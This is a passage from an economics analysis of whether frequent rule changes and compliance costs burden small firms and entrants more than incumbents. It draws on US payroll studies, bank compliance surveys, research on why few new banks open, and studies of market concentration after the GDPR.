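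A firm with early warning can include the new duty in work it had already planned. If warning cuts the incumbent's cost from $400,000 to $100,000 per change, the incumbent pays $500,000 over the five years, while the entrant still pays $2.6 million. The entrant's disadvantage is then $2.1 million, more than twice what it would be if the rules never changed. With these figures, churn favours the incumbent if warning saves it more than a fifth of the cost of each change.

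Eyal-Cohen's best example concerns influence over rules as well as advance warning of changes. Indian Head, a newcomer, made plastic tubing for electrical wires and asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve it in the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments had adopted as law. Allied Tube, then the largest American producer of steel tubing, recruited 155 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. Together with other steel manufacturers, it spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses, and the proposal failed. In 1988 the US Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying immune from antitrust law. The case supports the claim that incumbents can dominate rulemaking, but here the newcomer needed the rules to change, so an incumbent with that much influence might prefer a code that is never revised.

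Early warning of a rule change helps a firm most when officials settle the change in private talks before publishing it. By contrast, a delegated act in the EU normally gives every firm the same public notice, months in advance, although a small firm may have nobody free to read it. An abrupt change can surprise even the largest companies, as the export controls of June 2026 surprised Anthropic.

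Some evidence suggests that firms learn a regulator's requirements more easily when others have gone first. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a Brookings commentary (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026), cites a study of medical devices. Firms that introduced the first device of a new kind spent about a third longer in the US approval process than those that followed, and the delays fell when regulators published objective guidance. In effect, the pioneers bore the delay of clarifying the rules for their successors. But a pioneer may itself be a start-up, and the study concerns unclear requirements for new products, so it cannot show how incumbents and entrants fare after a rule is revised.

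### The value of waiting

Uncertainty about future rules costs firms money even if the rules never change. For example, a company may have the option to spend $1 million on an AI product, with no way to get the money back. Next year, a regulator is equally likely to choose a lenient rule, under which the product earns $1.6 million over its life, or a strict one, under which it earns $600,000. Investing now earns $1.1 million on average, a profit of $100,000.

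The company could instead wait for the decision and invest only if the rule is lenient. Suppose the delay costs it $100,000 in lost sales. It then makes $500,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $250,000 on average. That is $150,000 more than it would make by investing now, which is also profitable on average. Waiting is worth more because the company cannot undo the investment. If it could sell the product for what it cost, it would invest immediately, sell the product if the strict rule came, and make $300,000 on average.

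The delay doesn't appear in a compliance budget or in the formula, because the company pays nobody for it. A scheduled review can cause the delay even if it leaves the rule unchanged.

Waiting is easier for a company with other income, whose engineers can work on something else for a year. A start-up with only this product has to keep paying its engineers while it waits. If their salaries come to $200,000, waiting is worth only $50,000, and the start-up does better to invest immediately, provided that its investors will take the risk. However, uncertain regulation can also lead firms to choose smaller investments with shorter lead times, as Teisberg showed in a 1993 paper cited by Davis.

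Uncertainty may also keep firms already in the market from investing or selling capital. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a model by Nicholas Bloom in which greater uncertainty widens the range of conditions under which firms do neither. Equipment and other resources then move more slowly to the most productive firms. If both entry and exit slow down, a concentration index may hardly change for years even though the market has become less competitive.

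A government can reduce the value of waiting by committing in advance. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) calculates the cost of doing so in a small model. A firm can invest 6 units. It then earns 1 unit per period, for at most two periods, and receives a government subsidy in the second period. Each unit of subsidy costs the government either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and nobody knows which until the second period. The government wants the firm to invest in the first period.

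If the government could reserve the subsidy for firms that invest early, its cheapest promise would be a subsidy of 8 when subsidies are cheap and 0 when they are expensive. The average of 4 exactly covers the firm's loss. But if the government must pay regardless of when the firm invested, the firm can wait, see which case has arisen, and invest only when the subsidy is 8, gaining 1.5 on average. To remove the gain from waiting, the government has to promise 5 in the cheap case and 3 in the expensive one. The average subsidy is still 4, but the government's average cost rises from 4 to 5.5.

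The model is about subsidies, but regulators face the same tension. If they revise a rule whenever new facts emerge, firms have a reason to wait for those facts, but if they cannot revise it, the government is committed to a policy it may regret.

### Complexity, unpredictability and young firms

Davis gives three reasons why complicated regulation burdens young and small firms most. Some costs are fixed, such as payroll paperwork, which a firm must file whether it has one employee or a thousand. Young firms have had less time to learn the rules and build procedures. Large incumbents also have more capacity to lobby for exemptions and waivers, and more to gain from doing so.

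Davis also cites two historical trends. Firms less than about five years old accounted for 18 per cent of US employment in the late 1980s and just over 9 per cent in 2013. Over 56 years the Code of Federal Regulations, which collects all federal rules in force, grew eightfold to nearly 180,000 pages. Davis acknowledges that other factors contributed to the decline of young firms, and two long trends are weak evidence that one caused the other. The page count also measures how many rules there are, not how often they change.

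Research on policy uncertainty comes closer to measuring the effect of changing rules. Davis, Scott Baker and Nicholas Bloom built an index that tracks how often newspaper articles mention the economy, policy and uncertainty together. When the index rises, investment and hiring grow more slowly at firms in sectors that depend heavily on government policy, such as defence, healthcare and finance. *Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2023), a review, lists five studies that found that policy uncertainty reduces firms' investment.

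There is less evidence on firm size. *Enterprise value, economic and policy uncertainties* (2025) summarises a 2014 study by Kang and colleagues, in which policy uncertainty reduced investment, especially in recessions and at firms whose own prospects were uncertain, but did not seem to affect the largest firms. This pattern would support the argument about concentration, but Kang and colleagues used a database of mostly listed companies, so even their small firms were much larger than a fifteen-person start-up, and their index covered tax and inflation as well as regulation. Vinals Musquera and Brennen also conclude that uncertainty discourages investment most among smaller firms, but they note that most start-ups fail for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as weak demand or lack of money.

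Uncertainty is also different from frequent change. The Bush-era US tax cuts were set to expire at the end of 2010. Congress extended them two weeks beforehand, for only two years, and settled the next dispute in the early hours of 2013. Knowing the date did not help firms plan, because they could not predict the decision. AI firms in the EU had a similar problem in July 2026, with a known date and an unpredictable decision. Conversely, a rule that changed every January according to a published formula would have a high n but cause little uncertainty.

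Businesses may welcome unpredictable change if they expect it to lighten their duties. Donald Trump's election in November 2016 pushed up Davis's measure of uncertainty about financial regulation. But the Kenan Institute reports that, on the day after the vote, shares in companies highly exposed to federal agencies did significantly better than others. Investors apparently cared more about the direction of the change than about its uncertainty.

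Unstable rules can also discourage the investments they are meant to encourage. Davis explains this with a 1983 model by Kip Viscusi, in which a firm decides how much to produce and how clean or safe to make its product. If the firm cannot easily reverse its investments, it builds less capacity when a strict rule is possible and spends less on cleanliness or safety when a lenient one is possible. A 2017 study by Dorsey found the second effect at American coal-fired power plants during a long court challenge to limits on sulphur dioxide. Plants that were less likely to face strict limits invested less in pollution controls and cut their emissions less. An AI company that expects the next revision to drop a testing duty has the same reason to put off building the tests.

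## Compliance costs by firm size in the US economy and its banks

The examples so far assumed that a rule change costs small firms a larger share of their revenue. Economists have tested a similar claim with payroll records from across the US economy and surveys in which US bankers estimate their own compliance costs. These studies mostly measured standing cost, not adjustment cost.

### Compliance jobs across the economy

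Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated what firms spend on compliance from the jobs they pay for. They searched the 19,636 task descriptions in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, for words such as "regulation", discarded false matches (such as "codes" meaning computer code), and kept 829 tasks. From these they calculated the share of each occupation's work that concerns regulation, which was highest for compliance officers, at 34.3 per cent.

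The economists then applied these percentages to a government wage survey of about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. Suppose a firm pays a compliance officer $80,000 and pays $60,000 each to nine other people whose jobs have nothing to do with regulation. Its compliance payroll is 34.3 per cent of the officer's $80,000, or $27,440, which is 4.4 per cent of its total payroll of $620,000. The actual average in the survey was 1.34 per cent, or 3.33 per cent on a broader definition that includes tax work.

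The share of payroll that firms spent on compliance rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. At firms with around 500 employees, the share was about 47 per cent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than at the largest. The later journal version, Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, gives the same two figures. The pattern also held among single-state firms, though firms in several states spent more than single-state firms of the same size.

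Relative compliance costs probably fall above 500 employees because some of the costs are fixed. Specialists do almost three times as large a share of compliance work in firms of 5,000 employees as in firms of 50. Below 500 employees, relative costs rise with firm size mostly because US rules are tiered, with lighter requirements for smaller firms. The economists found no evidence that small firms spend less because inspectors leave them alone.

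Compliance takes a smaller share of payroll at the fifteen-person seller of hiring software than at a rival with 500 staff. By this measure, the premise that smaller firms pay a larger share holds only among firms with more than 500 staff. The pattern may differ for revenue, because payroll can be a very different share of revenue at a software company than at a shop. Trebbi and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Thomas Hopkins, which found that paperwork and tax compliance cost the smallest firms about twice as much, relative to revenue, as the largest.

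Federal agencies have to estimate how many hours the public spends complying with their rules. Trebbi and colleagues also tracked how these estimates changed over three years at twelve agencies as the agencies enacted and retired rules. When requirements grew, medium and large firms raised the compliance share of their payroll by much more than the smallest firms did. This is the closest the study comes to measuring adjustment, and it counts against the premise. However, it captures only the net change in hours. If an agency replaces one rule with another that takes just as long to follow, the estimate stays the same, although every firm under the rule has to adapt.

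More importantly, Trebbi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not separately measure the one-time costs of learning the rules, building compliance systems and getting to know the regulators. Firms face these costs again with each revision, so the study leaves out the expense that matters most to the argument about churn.

Their method would miss much of that expense in any case. It counts a fixed percentage of each occupation's pay as compliance cost, so a founder who spends two weeks on an amendment adds nothing to the firm's measured total. An outside lawyer adds nothing either, because the economists counted only employees. In industry surveys they cite, outside advisers account for 2.8 per cent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 per cent in manufacturing, but the share may well be higher at firms too small to employ a specialist. If a large firm keeps a permanent team to follow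 new rules, the data include the whole team's pay. The index may therefore understate the cost of rule changes for small firms compared with large ones.

Trebbi and colleagues checked whether staff at small firms do more regulatory work than their job titles suggest. In 14 million job advertisements, mid-sized firms asked for more regulatory skills than small firms did for the same occupation. This result addresses the concern about routine duties, but it is less reassuring about occasional ones, because few employers would mention work on a rule change that comes every other year in a job advertisement.

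The data on the oil and gas industry have the same limitation. Congress exempted the industry from some environmental rules in 2005, and the Obama administration tightened regulation after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. The industry's compliance share of payroll fell after 2005 relative to related industries, and rose after 2010. The figures show no initial cost of adapting to lighter rules, but the wage survey covers each workplace at most once every three years, so it could easily miss a short burst of extra work.

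### Counting restrictions in the rulebook

*Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, by Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, found that a 10 per cent increase in the restrictions on an industry was associated with about 0.5 per cent fewer small firms, with no similar change in the number of large firms. The paper used RegData, a database from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. RegData counts restrictive words, such as "shall" and "must", in the Code of Federal Regulations and estimates which industries they affect.

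The association was stronger after several years of growth in restrictions, and Chambers and colleagues conclude that policymakers should watch the flow of regulation as well as its level. They measured flow as growth in the number of restrictions, so this finding is not evidence about churn, which is how often agencies rewrite restrictions.

Trebbi and colleagues criticise word counts because they tend to rise whether lawmakers tighten the rules or loosen them. After the 2005 exemptions for oil and gas, RegData showed more regulation of the industry while the industry's spending on compliance staff was falling. This is a serious flaw in a measure of how strict the rules are, but it would be less serious in a measure of how much they change, since firms have to read exemptions too. Some of the effect that Chambers and colleagues attribute to stricter rules may therefore come from the rules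 changing, but their data cannot separate the two.

The two studies can both be right. Payroll records cover only existing firms, while a count of firms also reflects those that close or never open. A start-up may find the yearly cost of compliance modest but the cost of getting started too high. The definition of "small" also matters, because US statistics usually count every firm with fewer than 500 employees as small, which would include firms near the top of the upside-down U.

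### What bankers report

Banks offer more direct evidence because the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state banking regulators, surveys them every year about their compliance costs. *Scale Matters* (2016), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses the answers for 2014. Of the 974 institutions that took part, it analyzes 469 banks with assets of up to $10 billion that reported some compliance spending.

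Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 a year on compliance, or 8.7 per cent of their noninterest expense (salaries and all other costs except interest). Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1.8 million, or 2.9 per cent. These figures imply an exponent of about 0.7 in the formula for how costs grow with size, using noninterest expense in place of revenue. This exponent describes yearly compliance costs, and the cost of a single rule change may grow with size at a different rate.

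The economists tested whether larger banks spend proportionally less on compliance because they comply less well. They used confidential ratings in which supervisors judge a bank's management, including its control of risk and compliance with the law. They found no sign that performance worsened with size, and the larger size groups tended to have a higher share of top-rated banks.

These results are hard to reconcile with the payroll data. A bank that spends under $2 million a year on everything except interest can employ perhaps twenty people, and one that spends $60 million can employ several hundred. The payroll index rises with size up to a peak at 500 employees and then falls, a pattern Trebbi and colleagues found in their broad finance group too. Both banks are probably below that peak, yet the bankers' estimates fall by two-thirds over much the same range.

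Part of the conflict may come from what each method counts. A banker can include consultants, software and the hours that a loan officer spends on forms. The payroll index misses these costs or covers them only through an average for the occupation. Bankers may also exaggerate. The St. Louis Fed article warns that its results are biased if small banks have a reason to overstate their burden, and banks that want lighter rules have such a reason.

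A later study found a narrower gap between small and large banks than the threefold one in the 2014 data. According to CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*, the St. Louis Fed pooled answers for 2014 to 2016 from more than 1,000 banks. Compliance made up nearly 10 per cent of noninterest expense at the smallest banks and just over 5 per cent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets.

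*Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) has the longest record of compliance costs by bank size. It uses an annual survey run by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which favours lighter rules for small banks and employs Thomas Siems as its chief economist. Each year from 2015 to 2024, bankers estimated how much of their spending on personnel, data processing, legal services, accounting and auditing, and consulting went to compliance. Siems matched the answers to the banks' financial reports, sorted the banks by assets, and compared the smallest quarter with the largest.

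Both groups are fairly small banks. In 2024 the smallest quarter had assets below $188 million and the largest quarter had assets above $922 million. Between 370 and 606 banks answered each year, or 9.0 to 12.4 per cent of all US commercial banks. The table shows personnel costs, which were the largest category in the 2014 data, and the gap in legal costs.

| Year | Personnel costs due to compliance, smallest quarter | Personnel costs due to compliance, largest quarter | Personnel gap (points) | Legal gap (points) |
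|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12.4% | 5.6% | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| 2016 | 13.0% | 8.6% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 2017 | 15.3% | 8.8% | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 2018 | 13.8% | 7.8% | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| 2019 | 15.5% | 7.3% | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020 | 11.0% | 7.0% | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| 2021 | 11.5% | 5.8% | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| 2022 | 11.8% | 7.5% | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 2024 | 13.9% | 9.6% | 4.3 | 3.6 |

The personnel gap ranged from 3.8 to 8.2 points and was statistically significant every year. The gap was 5.7 to 10.5 points for data processing, 5.8 to 17.0 for accounting and auditing, and 19.8 to 34.0 for consulting. The consulting figures are shares of the consulting budget, so the gap may be large because small banks buy little consulting for any other purpose.

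Legal costs are the exception. Small banks reported a higher share every year, but only the 2017 gap was statistically significant, even though Siems used a one-sided test, which makes it easier to find that small banks pay more. The St. Louis Fed economists had also found that compliance-related legal costs took much the same share at banks of every size. New rules are one of the main reasons to consult a lawyer, so if adapting to change hit small banks especially hard, legal costs would be one of the first places to look for the effect. However, small banks may take the same questions to consultants, and the gap is widest in consulting costs.

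Siems and Ross acknowledge in *Too Small to Scale* that one banker may label as "compliance" what another calls "operations", and that the data show correlation without proving cause. The low response rate may also bias the results, since bankers who resent regulation may be more likely to answer. The survey omits banks that have closed or been sold, for which compliance may have cost the most. Most important here, the supervisors never asked bankers to separate the cost of following existing rules from the cost of adapting to new ones. A question added in 2025 splits compliance costs by type of regulation, such as consumer protection or money laundering, but does not make that distinction.

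### Did the gap follow the pace of rule changes?

If frequent rule changes hurt small banks most, the gap in compliance costs between small and large banks should widen in years when the rules change a lot. Testing this requires a yearly measure of how much banking rules change, and the usual data series are poor substitutes. The page count of the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal of new and proposed rules, covers the whole economy. A simple count of banking rules would treat major and minor ones alike.

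Even a good count might explain little, because the survey data are noisy. In the smallest survey year, each quarter of the sample held only about 92 banks, and the personnel gap often moved by two points or more from one year to the next. Congress eased several rules for smaller banks in May 2018, while that year's survey was under way. The gap was 6.0 points that spring and 8.2 a year later, the highest of the decade. This 2.2-point rise could easily be chance, though adapting to the lighter rules might have caused it. The gap fell by 2.4 points between 2015 and 2016 and by about 4 between 2019 and 2020.

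The personnel gap narrowed over the decade, from an average of 6.4 points in the first five years to 4.5 in the last five. The data-processing gap also narrowed, while the accounting gap widened. Compliance's share of personnel costs rose from 5.6 to 9.6 per cent among the larger banks and from 12.4 to 13.9 per cent among the smallest. The banks in the top quarter had become much bigger by 2024, which makes the comparison over time less reliable.

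*The Effects of Regulatory Compliance for Small Banks Around Crisis-Based Regulation* (Cyree, 2016) comes closest to testing the effects of repeated regulatory change. It follows US bank holding companies with less than $5 billion in assets from 1991 to 2014, through three major reforms. Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act in 1991 after a wave of bank failures, the PATRIOT Act in 2001 after the September 11 attacks, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 after the financial crisis.

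The three reforms had different effects. Cyree found little evidence of a heavier burden after the 1991 act. After the PATRIOT Act, which extended the rules against money laundering, small banks hired more staff and average pay rose. After Dodd-Frank, five of six indicators pointed to a heavier burden: pretax profits fell relative to assets, banks made fewer loans per employee and spent less on technology and buildings, staff grew faster, and salaries rose relative to assets.

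If every major change imposed a similar cost, the 1991 act should have had a clearer effect, so the results suggest that a reform's content matters more than change itself. They also fit the claim by Chambers and colleagues that burdens compound as rules accumulate, since the effects grew from one reform to the next. Three reforms are too few to choose between these explanations.

Cyree acknowledges that the measures are crude. Banks' regulatory filings contain no entry for compliance costs, so Cyree had to infer them from profits, staff, pay and lending. A bank that passed the whole cost on to borrowers would show no fall in profit. The economy was also weak and interest rates were very low in the years after Dodd-Frank, and both reduce profits and lending regardless of the rules. The sample contains no large banks, so Cyree could not test whether the rules hurt small banks more than large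 ones.

Dodd-Frank brought a series of changes, because regulators spent years writing the rules it required. The Congressional Research Service's *How Have Small Banks Been Affected by Financial Reform?* lists 14 major rules that banking regulators had issued since 2010 under Dodd-Frank or Basel III, the international standards on bank capital. Thirteen of them contained exemptions or lighter requirements for small banks. The Philadelphia Fed's *How Dodd-Frank Affects Small Bank Costs* (2016) concludes that new mortgage rules probably had a significant effect on small banks despite a wide range of exemptions. It also concludes that limits on debit card fees do not appear to have hurt small banks. Bankers complained about those limits, which is a reason to treat their own reports with caution.

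### Why the number of banks fell

*Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent*, an article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the popular version of the argument about consolidation. It reports that the number of community banks fell from 6,802 in 2012 to 4,750 in 2019, and blames Dodd-Frank for applying the same framework to them as to the largest banks. The exemptions in 13 of the 14 major rules contradict the claim that the framework was the same.

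The timing also weakens the claim that Dodd-Frank caused the decline in bank numbers. The United States had about 14,400 commercial banks in 1985 and about 6,500 in 2010, a fall of roughly 3 per cent a year before the act could have had any effect. Part of that earlier decline came from removing rules. Many states had once confined a bank to a single office or a small area, and when states and Congress lifted these limits, banks could merge across a much wider territory. By Siems's counts, the number of commercial banks fell from 5,338 in 2015 to 3,914 in 2024, or about 3.4 per cent a year. Siems and Ross say that the decline in community banks accelerated after 2010, but the acceleration did not last. The yearly fall in commercial banks averaged about 4 per cent up to 2019 and less than 3 per cent after that.

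Compliance costs probably pushed some banks to sell. *Reg burden hits small hardest*, an article in the trade magazine Banking Exchange, reports on a 2018 St. Louis Fed study in which 85 per cent of bankers in the latest survey called regulatory costs important when they considered acquisition offers. But other factors, such as the owner's age or the price offered, may have mattered more, and the figure does not show how many of these banks would have stayed independent under lighter rules.

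The shortage of new banks also accounts for much of the fall in the number of banks. An average of more than 130 banks opened each year from 1976 to 2009. If 130 had opened in each of the nine years from 2015 to 2024 and survived, they would have offset 1,170 of the net loss of 1,424 banks.

In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2014), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, asked how much of this shortage regulation caused. They noted that only four new banks opened from 2010 to 2015. They modelled the decision to open a bank in a given county and year from 1976 to 2013, using local population and income, local consumers' credit records, the interest rate set by the Federal Reserve, and markers for different periods of regulation. The model predicted that at least 75 per cent of the decline in new banks would have happened even if regulation had not changed after the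 crisis.

Low interest rates hurt new banks more than established ones, because established banks still earn interest on loans they made when rates were higher. New banks in the data held about 22 per cent of their assets in short-term funds that earn the current rate, compared with about 4 per cent at small established banks. The new banks' interest margins therefore closely followed the central bank's rate, with a correlation of 0.92.

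Adams and Gramlich also found signs that regulation was not the main cause of the decline in new banks. Noninterest costs, where much of the compliance cost would appear, showed no obvious increase at new or established banks. Established banks also opened fewer branches in new areas after the crisis. A 2009 change that required new banks to keep to their approved business plans for seven years instead of three could deter founders, but it cannot explain the drop in branch openings by established banks.

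The remaining 25 per cent is not an estimate of regulation's effect, which Adams and Gramlich say is hard to measure separately because the new rules arrived together with the weak economy. They considered measuring banking regulation by its number of pages, but rejected this because firms may also react to uncertainty about how officials will extend or enforce a rule. Their markers allow for that uncertainty, but a marker for a whole period cannot distinguish a year with ten rule changes from a year with one.

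Their explanation was tested when the Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero to more than 5 per cent in 2022 and 2023. New banks still did not return in large numbers. In a Kansas City Fed study, *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) report that an average of fewer than seven banks opened each year between 2010 and 2024, compared with 185 a year between 1960 and 2006. They also note that each peak in new banks since 1983 was lower than the one before.

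Jones and colleagues modelled the yearly number of new banks from 1960 to 2023 and concluded that technology was the main cause of the recent decline and that regulation had a smaller effect. A bank can now serve customers far from its branches, so a town without a local bank is a less attractive place to open one. Large banks can also spread the cost of online banking over more customers. The study measures technology by total private spending on information technology, which grew for most of the period, so another long-term trend could explain part of the result.

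Jones and colleagues come closest in this research to measuring churn. In their model, fewer banks opened in years when the *Federal Register* had more pages, after controlling for economic growth, interest rates and the other factors. Since the Register prints each year's new and amended rules, its page count reflects how much the rules change more closely than it reflects the size of the rulebook. But the count also includes proposals, notices and repeals from every part of government. Jones and colleagues expect new rules to cost small and new banks more because these banks have fewer staff to share the work, but they did not test this separately.

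*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median US public company 4.1 per cent of its market value. These costs influenced private companies' decisions to go public more than public companies' decisions to leave the stock market, but they explained only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies.

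## Market concentration after the GDPR

Most of the banking research measures what compliance costs, so it gives only indirect evidence of whether the cost changes who stays in business. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), offers a more direct test of the premise that such costs change market structure. Supporters of the argument often cite it, and economists measured one affected market just before the law applied and again a week later.

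The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and gave firms until 25 May 2018 to prepare. Under the law, a firm may process personal data, which include IP addresses and cookie identifiers, only on one of six legal grounds, such as consent. It must collect no more data than it needs, keep them secure, report breaches, and let people see, correct, delete or transfer their data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and foreign firms that target people in the EU must comply too. The economist Jiménez Hernández points out that the law has no minimum size threshold, so small firms could not escape it as many small American firms escape US rules.

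### Websites and their suppliers

A news site may use one company to sell its advertising space, another to count its visitors and a third to host its videos. A visitor's browser contacts all three vendors when it opens the page, which lets researchers record a site's vendors from outside. Many vendors receive personal data, so a site that wants to reduce its risk under the GDPR can drop some of them.

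In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked 27,303 websites drawn from the 2,000 most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They scanned the sites 14 times between late May and early December 2018, posing as a visitor from France. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the GDPR deadline and 12.4 a week later, a fall of 15 per cent. Three quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline, so most sites had apparently waited until the last moment to cut vendors.

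The economists measured concentration by treating each tie between a website and a vendor as one unit sold, so a vendor's market share is its share of all ties, regardless of how much the sites pay. The HHI rose by 17 per cent in the first week. The table shows the index for all vendors and for the four largest categories, which make up 94 per cent of the ties that the economists could classify.

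| Category | HHI before the GDPR | Change after 1 week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The overall index rose 17 per cent, but only from 146 to 171, far below the 1,000 at which American authorities start to call a market moderately concentrated. It is so low partly because it pools every type of vendor and counts each of Google's services as a separate vendor. Together, those services held 28.8 per cent of all ties before the deadline and 31.9 per cent a week later. Counted as one firm, they would have added 829 points to the index before the deadline and 1,018 after, so an index that grouped vendors by owner would have been much higher and risen by many more points.

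Google and Facebook account for the whole increase in concentration. When Johnson and colleagues left the two companies out of the calculation, the concentration index fell by 6.2 per cent, from 46 to 43. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and then dropped one, kept Google's in 98.9 per cent of cases. Websites that made the same choice between Facebook and another social media vendor kept Facebook in 87.2 per cent of cases. The advantage therefore seems to have gone to two very large companies and not to larger vendors in general. Both companies still lost customers, and the share of sites that used Facebook fell from 49.8 to 45.0 per cent, but their market shares rose because their rivals lost more.

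### Why the effect faded

By December 2018 the average site used about as many vendors as it had before the GDPR, and the overall HHI had returned to its earlier level. Advertising, the category regulators had scrutinised most, was the only large category that was still more concentrated, by 6.3 per cent.

The 17 per cent figure often appears without mention that the overall increase had disappeared within about six months. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, gives the figure without this reversal in a passage on small and medium-sized firms and concludes that they are increasingly disadvantaged.

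Johnson and colleagues tested several explanations for the rebound. Sites that install a tool for collecting consent might feel free to bring vendors back, but few sites installed one after the first week, and the economists estimate that these tools explain only 1.4 per cent of the rebound. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6 per cent a year before the GDPR, and half a year of such growth would explain about a fifth of the rebound. Sites restored only about a third of the ties they had cut, and most of the recovery came from new ties with existing vendors they had not used before.

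Weak enforcement may explain much of the rest. National authorities, most of which said they lacked resources, did not fine any website over its vendors or cookies until the end of 2020. Websites may have cut vendors in May 2018 because they feared penalties, then become less cautious when none followed. The evidence is indirect. Sites used fewer vendors in weeks when more people in their visitors' countries searched online for information about the GDPR, and that interest dropped quickly over the summer. Johnson and colleagues call their measures flawed proxies for what websites expected regulators to do.

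If this explanation is right, concentration fell back because nobody enforced the rule, and a strictly enforced GDPR might have concentrated the market for longer. The study cannot test this because it has no control group. Many foreign websites fall under the GDPR, and others changed their practices voluntarily, so the economists could only compare each site with itself over time. They trust the first-week estimate most because other trends had little time to affect it. The return to the starting point by December is harder to attribute to the GDPR, since concentration might have risen or fallen by then without it.

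### A second measurement of the same market

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) covers a longer period in the same industry. The paper follows 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, using a public archive that visits sites about twice a month. The year of data before the GDPR made it possible to estimate existing trends. When the law took effect, contacts with outside suppliers fell by 7.6 per cent among EU websites with an EU audience, and by 2.2 per cent even among foreign sites with a foreign audience, which the law does not cover.

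Concentration rose here too, but by much less. The HHI, which in this study groups vendors by owner, rose by 16 points, or 1.7 per cent, from 951. Google's share of the whole market rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 per cent. Its share rose by 1.4 points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, and fell by 1.1 in video and audio players. Without Google, the HHI did not clearly change.

Both studies found that concentration increased because of Google, but their estimates differ by a factor of ten. The most likely cause of the difference is the visitor's location. The archive's computers are in California, so Peukert and colleagues mostly measured how websites treated American visitors. Three months after the deadline, Johnson and colleagues found that the same websites exposed an American visitor to 1.4 more vendors than a French one. The Californian data therefore probably understate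 the effect in Europe. They also lack a control group, and the HHI estimate rests on only 37 points in time. Apple and Mozilla tightened their browsers' limits on tracking cookies in September and October 2018, which may have affected the last weeks of data.

The GDPR may also have changed the balance among websites. Peukert and colleagues found that the reduction in vendors came mostly from less popular sites. Johnson and colleagues found deeper cuts at popular sites, which already had more vendors. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) measures website use after the law. Small sites were vulnerable, but the effect did not change steadily with size, and the researchers could not fully rule out that differences in data quality explain part of the pattern.

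### Production costs and profits

Counts of vendors show which ones lost customers, but they don't measure how much the law cost a firm. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) estimates that cost from the records of a global cloud-computing company. It compares domestic firms in the EU with similar American firms between 2015 and 2021. Two years after the GDPR began to apply, the EU firms stored 26 per cent less data and used 15 per cent less computing power relative to the American firms.

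To infer a cost from this behaviour, the economists modelled a firm that combines data and computing to produce information. The model predicts how much data a firm would use relative to computing, based on prices, the firm's past practice and the American trend, and attributes any shortfall to a hidden cost of holding data. This hidden cost raised the price of data by 22 per cent on average, ranging from 15 per cent in manufacturing to 28 per cent in software. Firms with more employees faced a smaller increase.

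The effect on a firm's total costs was much smaller because firms spend little on storing data compared with computing, staff and equipment. Variable production costs, which grow with output, rose by about 0.6 per cent in software, 0.16 per cent in services and 0.08 per cent in manufacturing. A software firm with $100 of sales and $90 of such costs would lose about 56 cents of its $10 profit, a loss that would cause few firms to close.

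However, the estimate leaves out fixed costs, such as hiring a data protection officer or building a data management system. A firm pays these regardless of how much data it stores, so they do not show up in its cloud use, and they are the costs most likely to hurt small firms. The study also excluded multinationals, so it could not compare a start-up with a company like Google. Fixed costs are the usual reason why rules burden small firms more, but Demirer and colleagues found that the cost per unit of data was also higher for smaller firms.

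Surveys that include fixed costs put the cost of compliance at about $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and $70 million for large ones. Large firms pay about 41 times as much, but many have more than 41 times the revenue, so they pay a smaller share of it. Consultants and a professional association produced these figures from firms' own estimates, which may be too high for the same reasons as the bankers' estimates.

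Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied the accounts of 276,638 companies with patents in 31 countries outside the EU from 2011 to 2020. For each industry in each country, they calculated the share of consumer sales that went to the EU, then tested whether firms in the more exposed industries did worse once the GDPR applied. Profits at exposed technology firms fell by 2.1 per cent while sales did not change, so the law seems to have hurt them by raising costs rather than by driving customers away. Smaller companies bore most of the burden.

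The published estimate is much lower than an earlier one that still circulates. The Living Library's *The GDPR effect*, which summarises the earlier version, reports that profits fell by 8 per cent and sales by 2 per cent, averaged over all companies that targeted EU markets.

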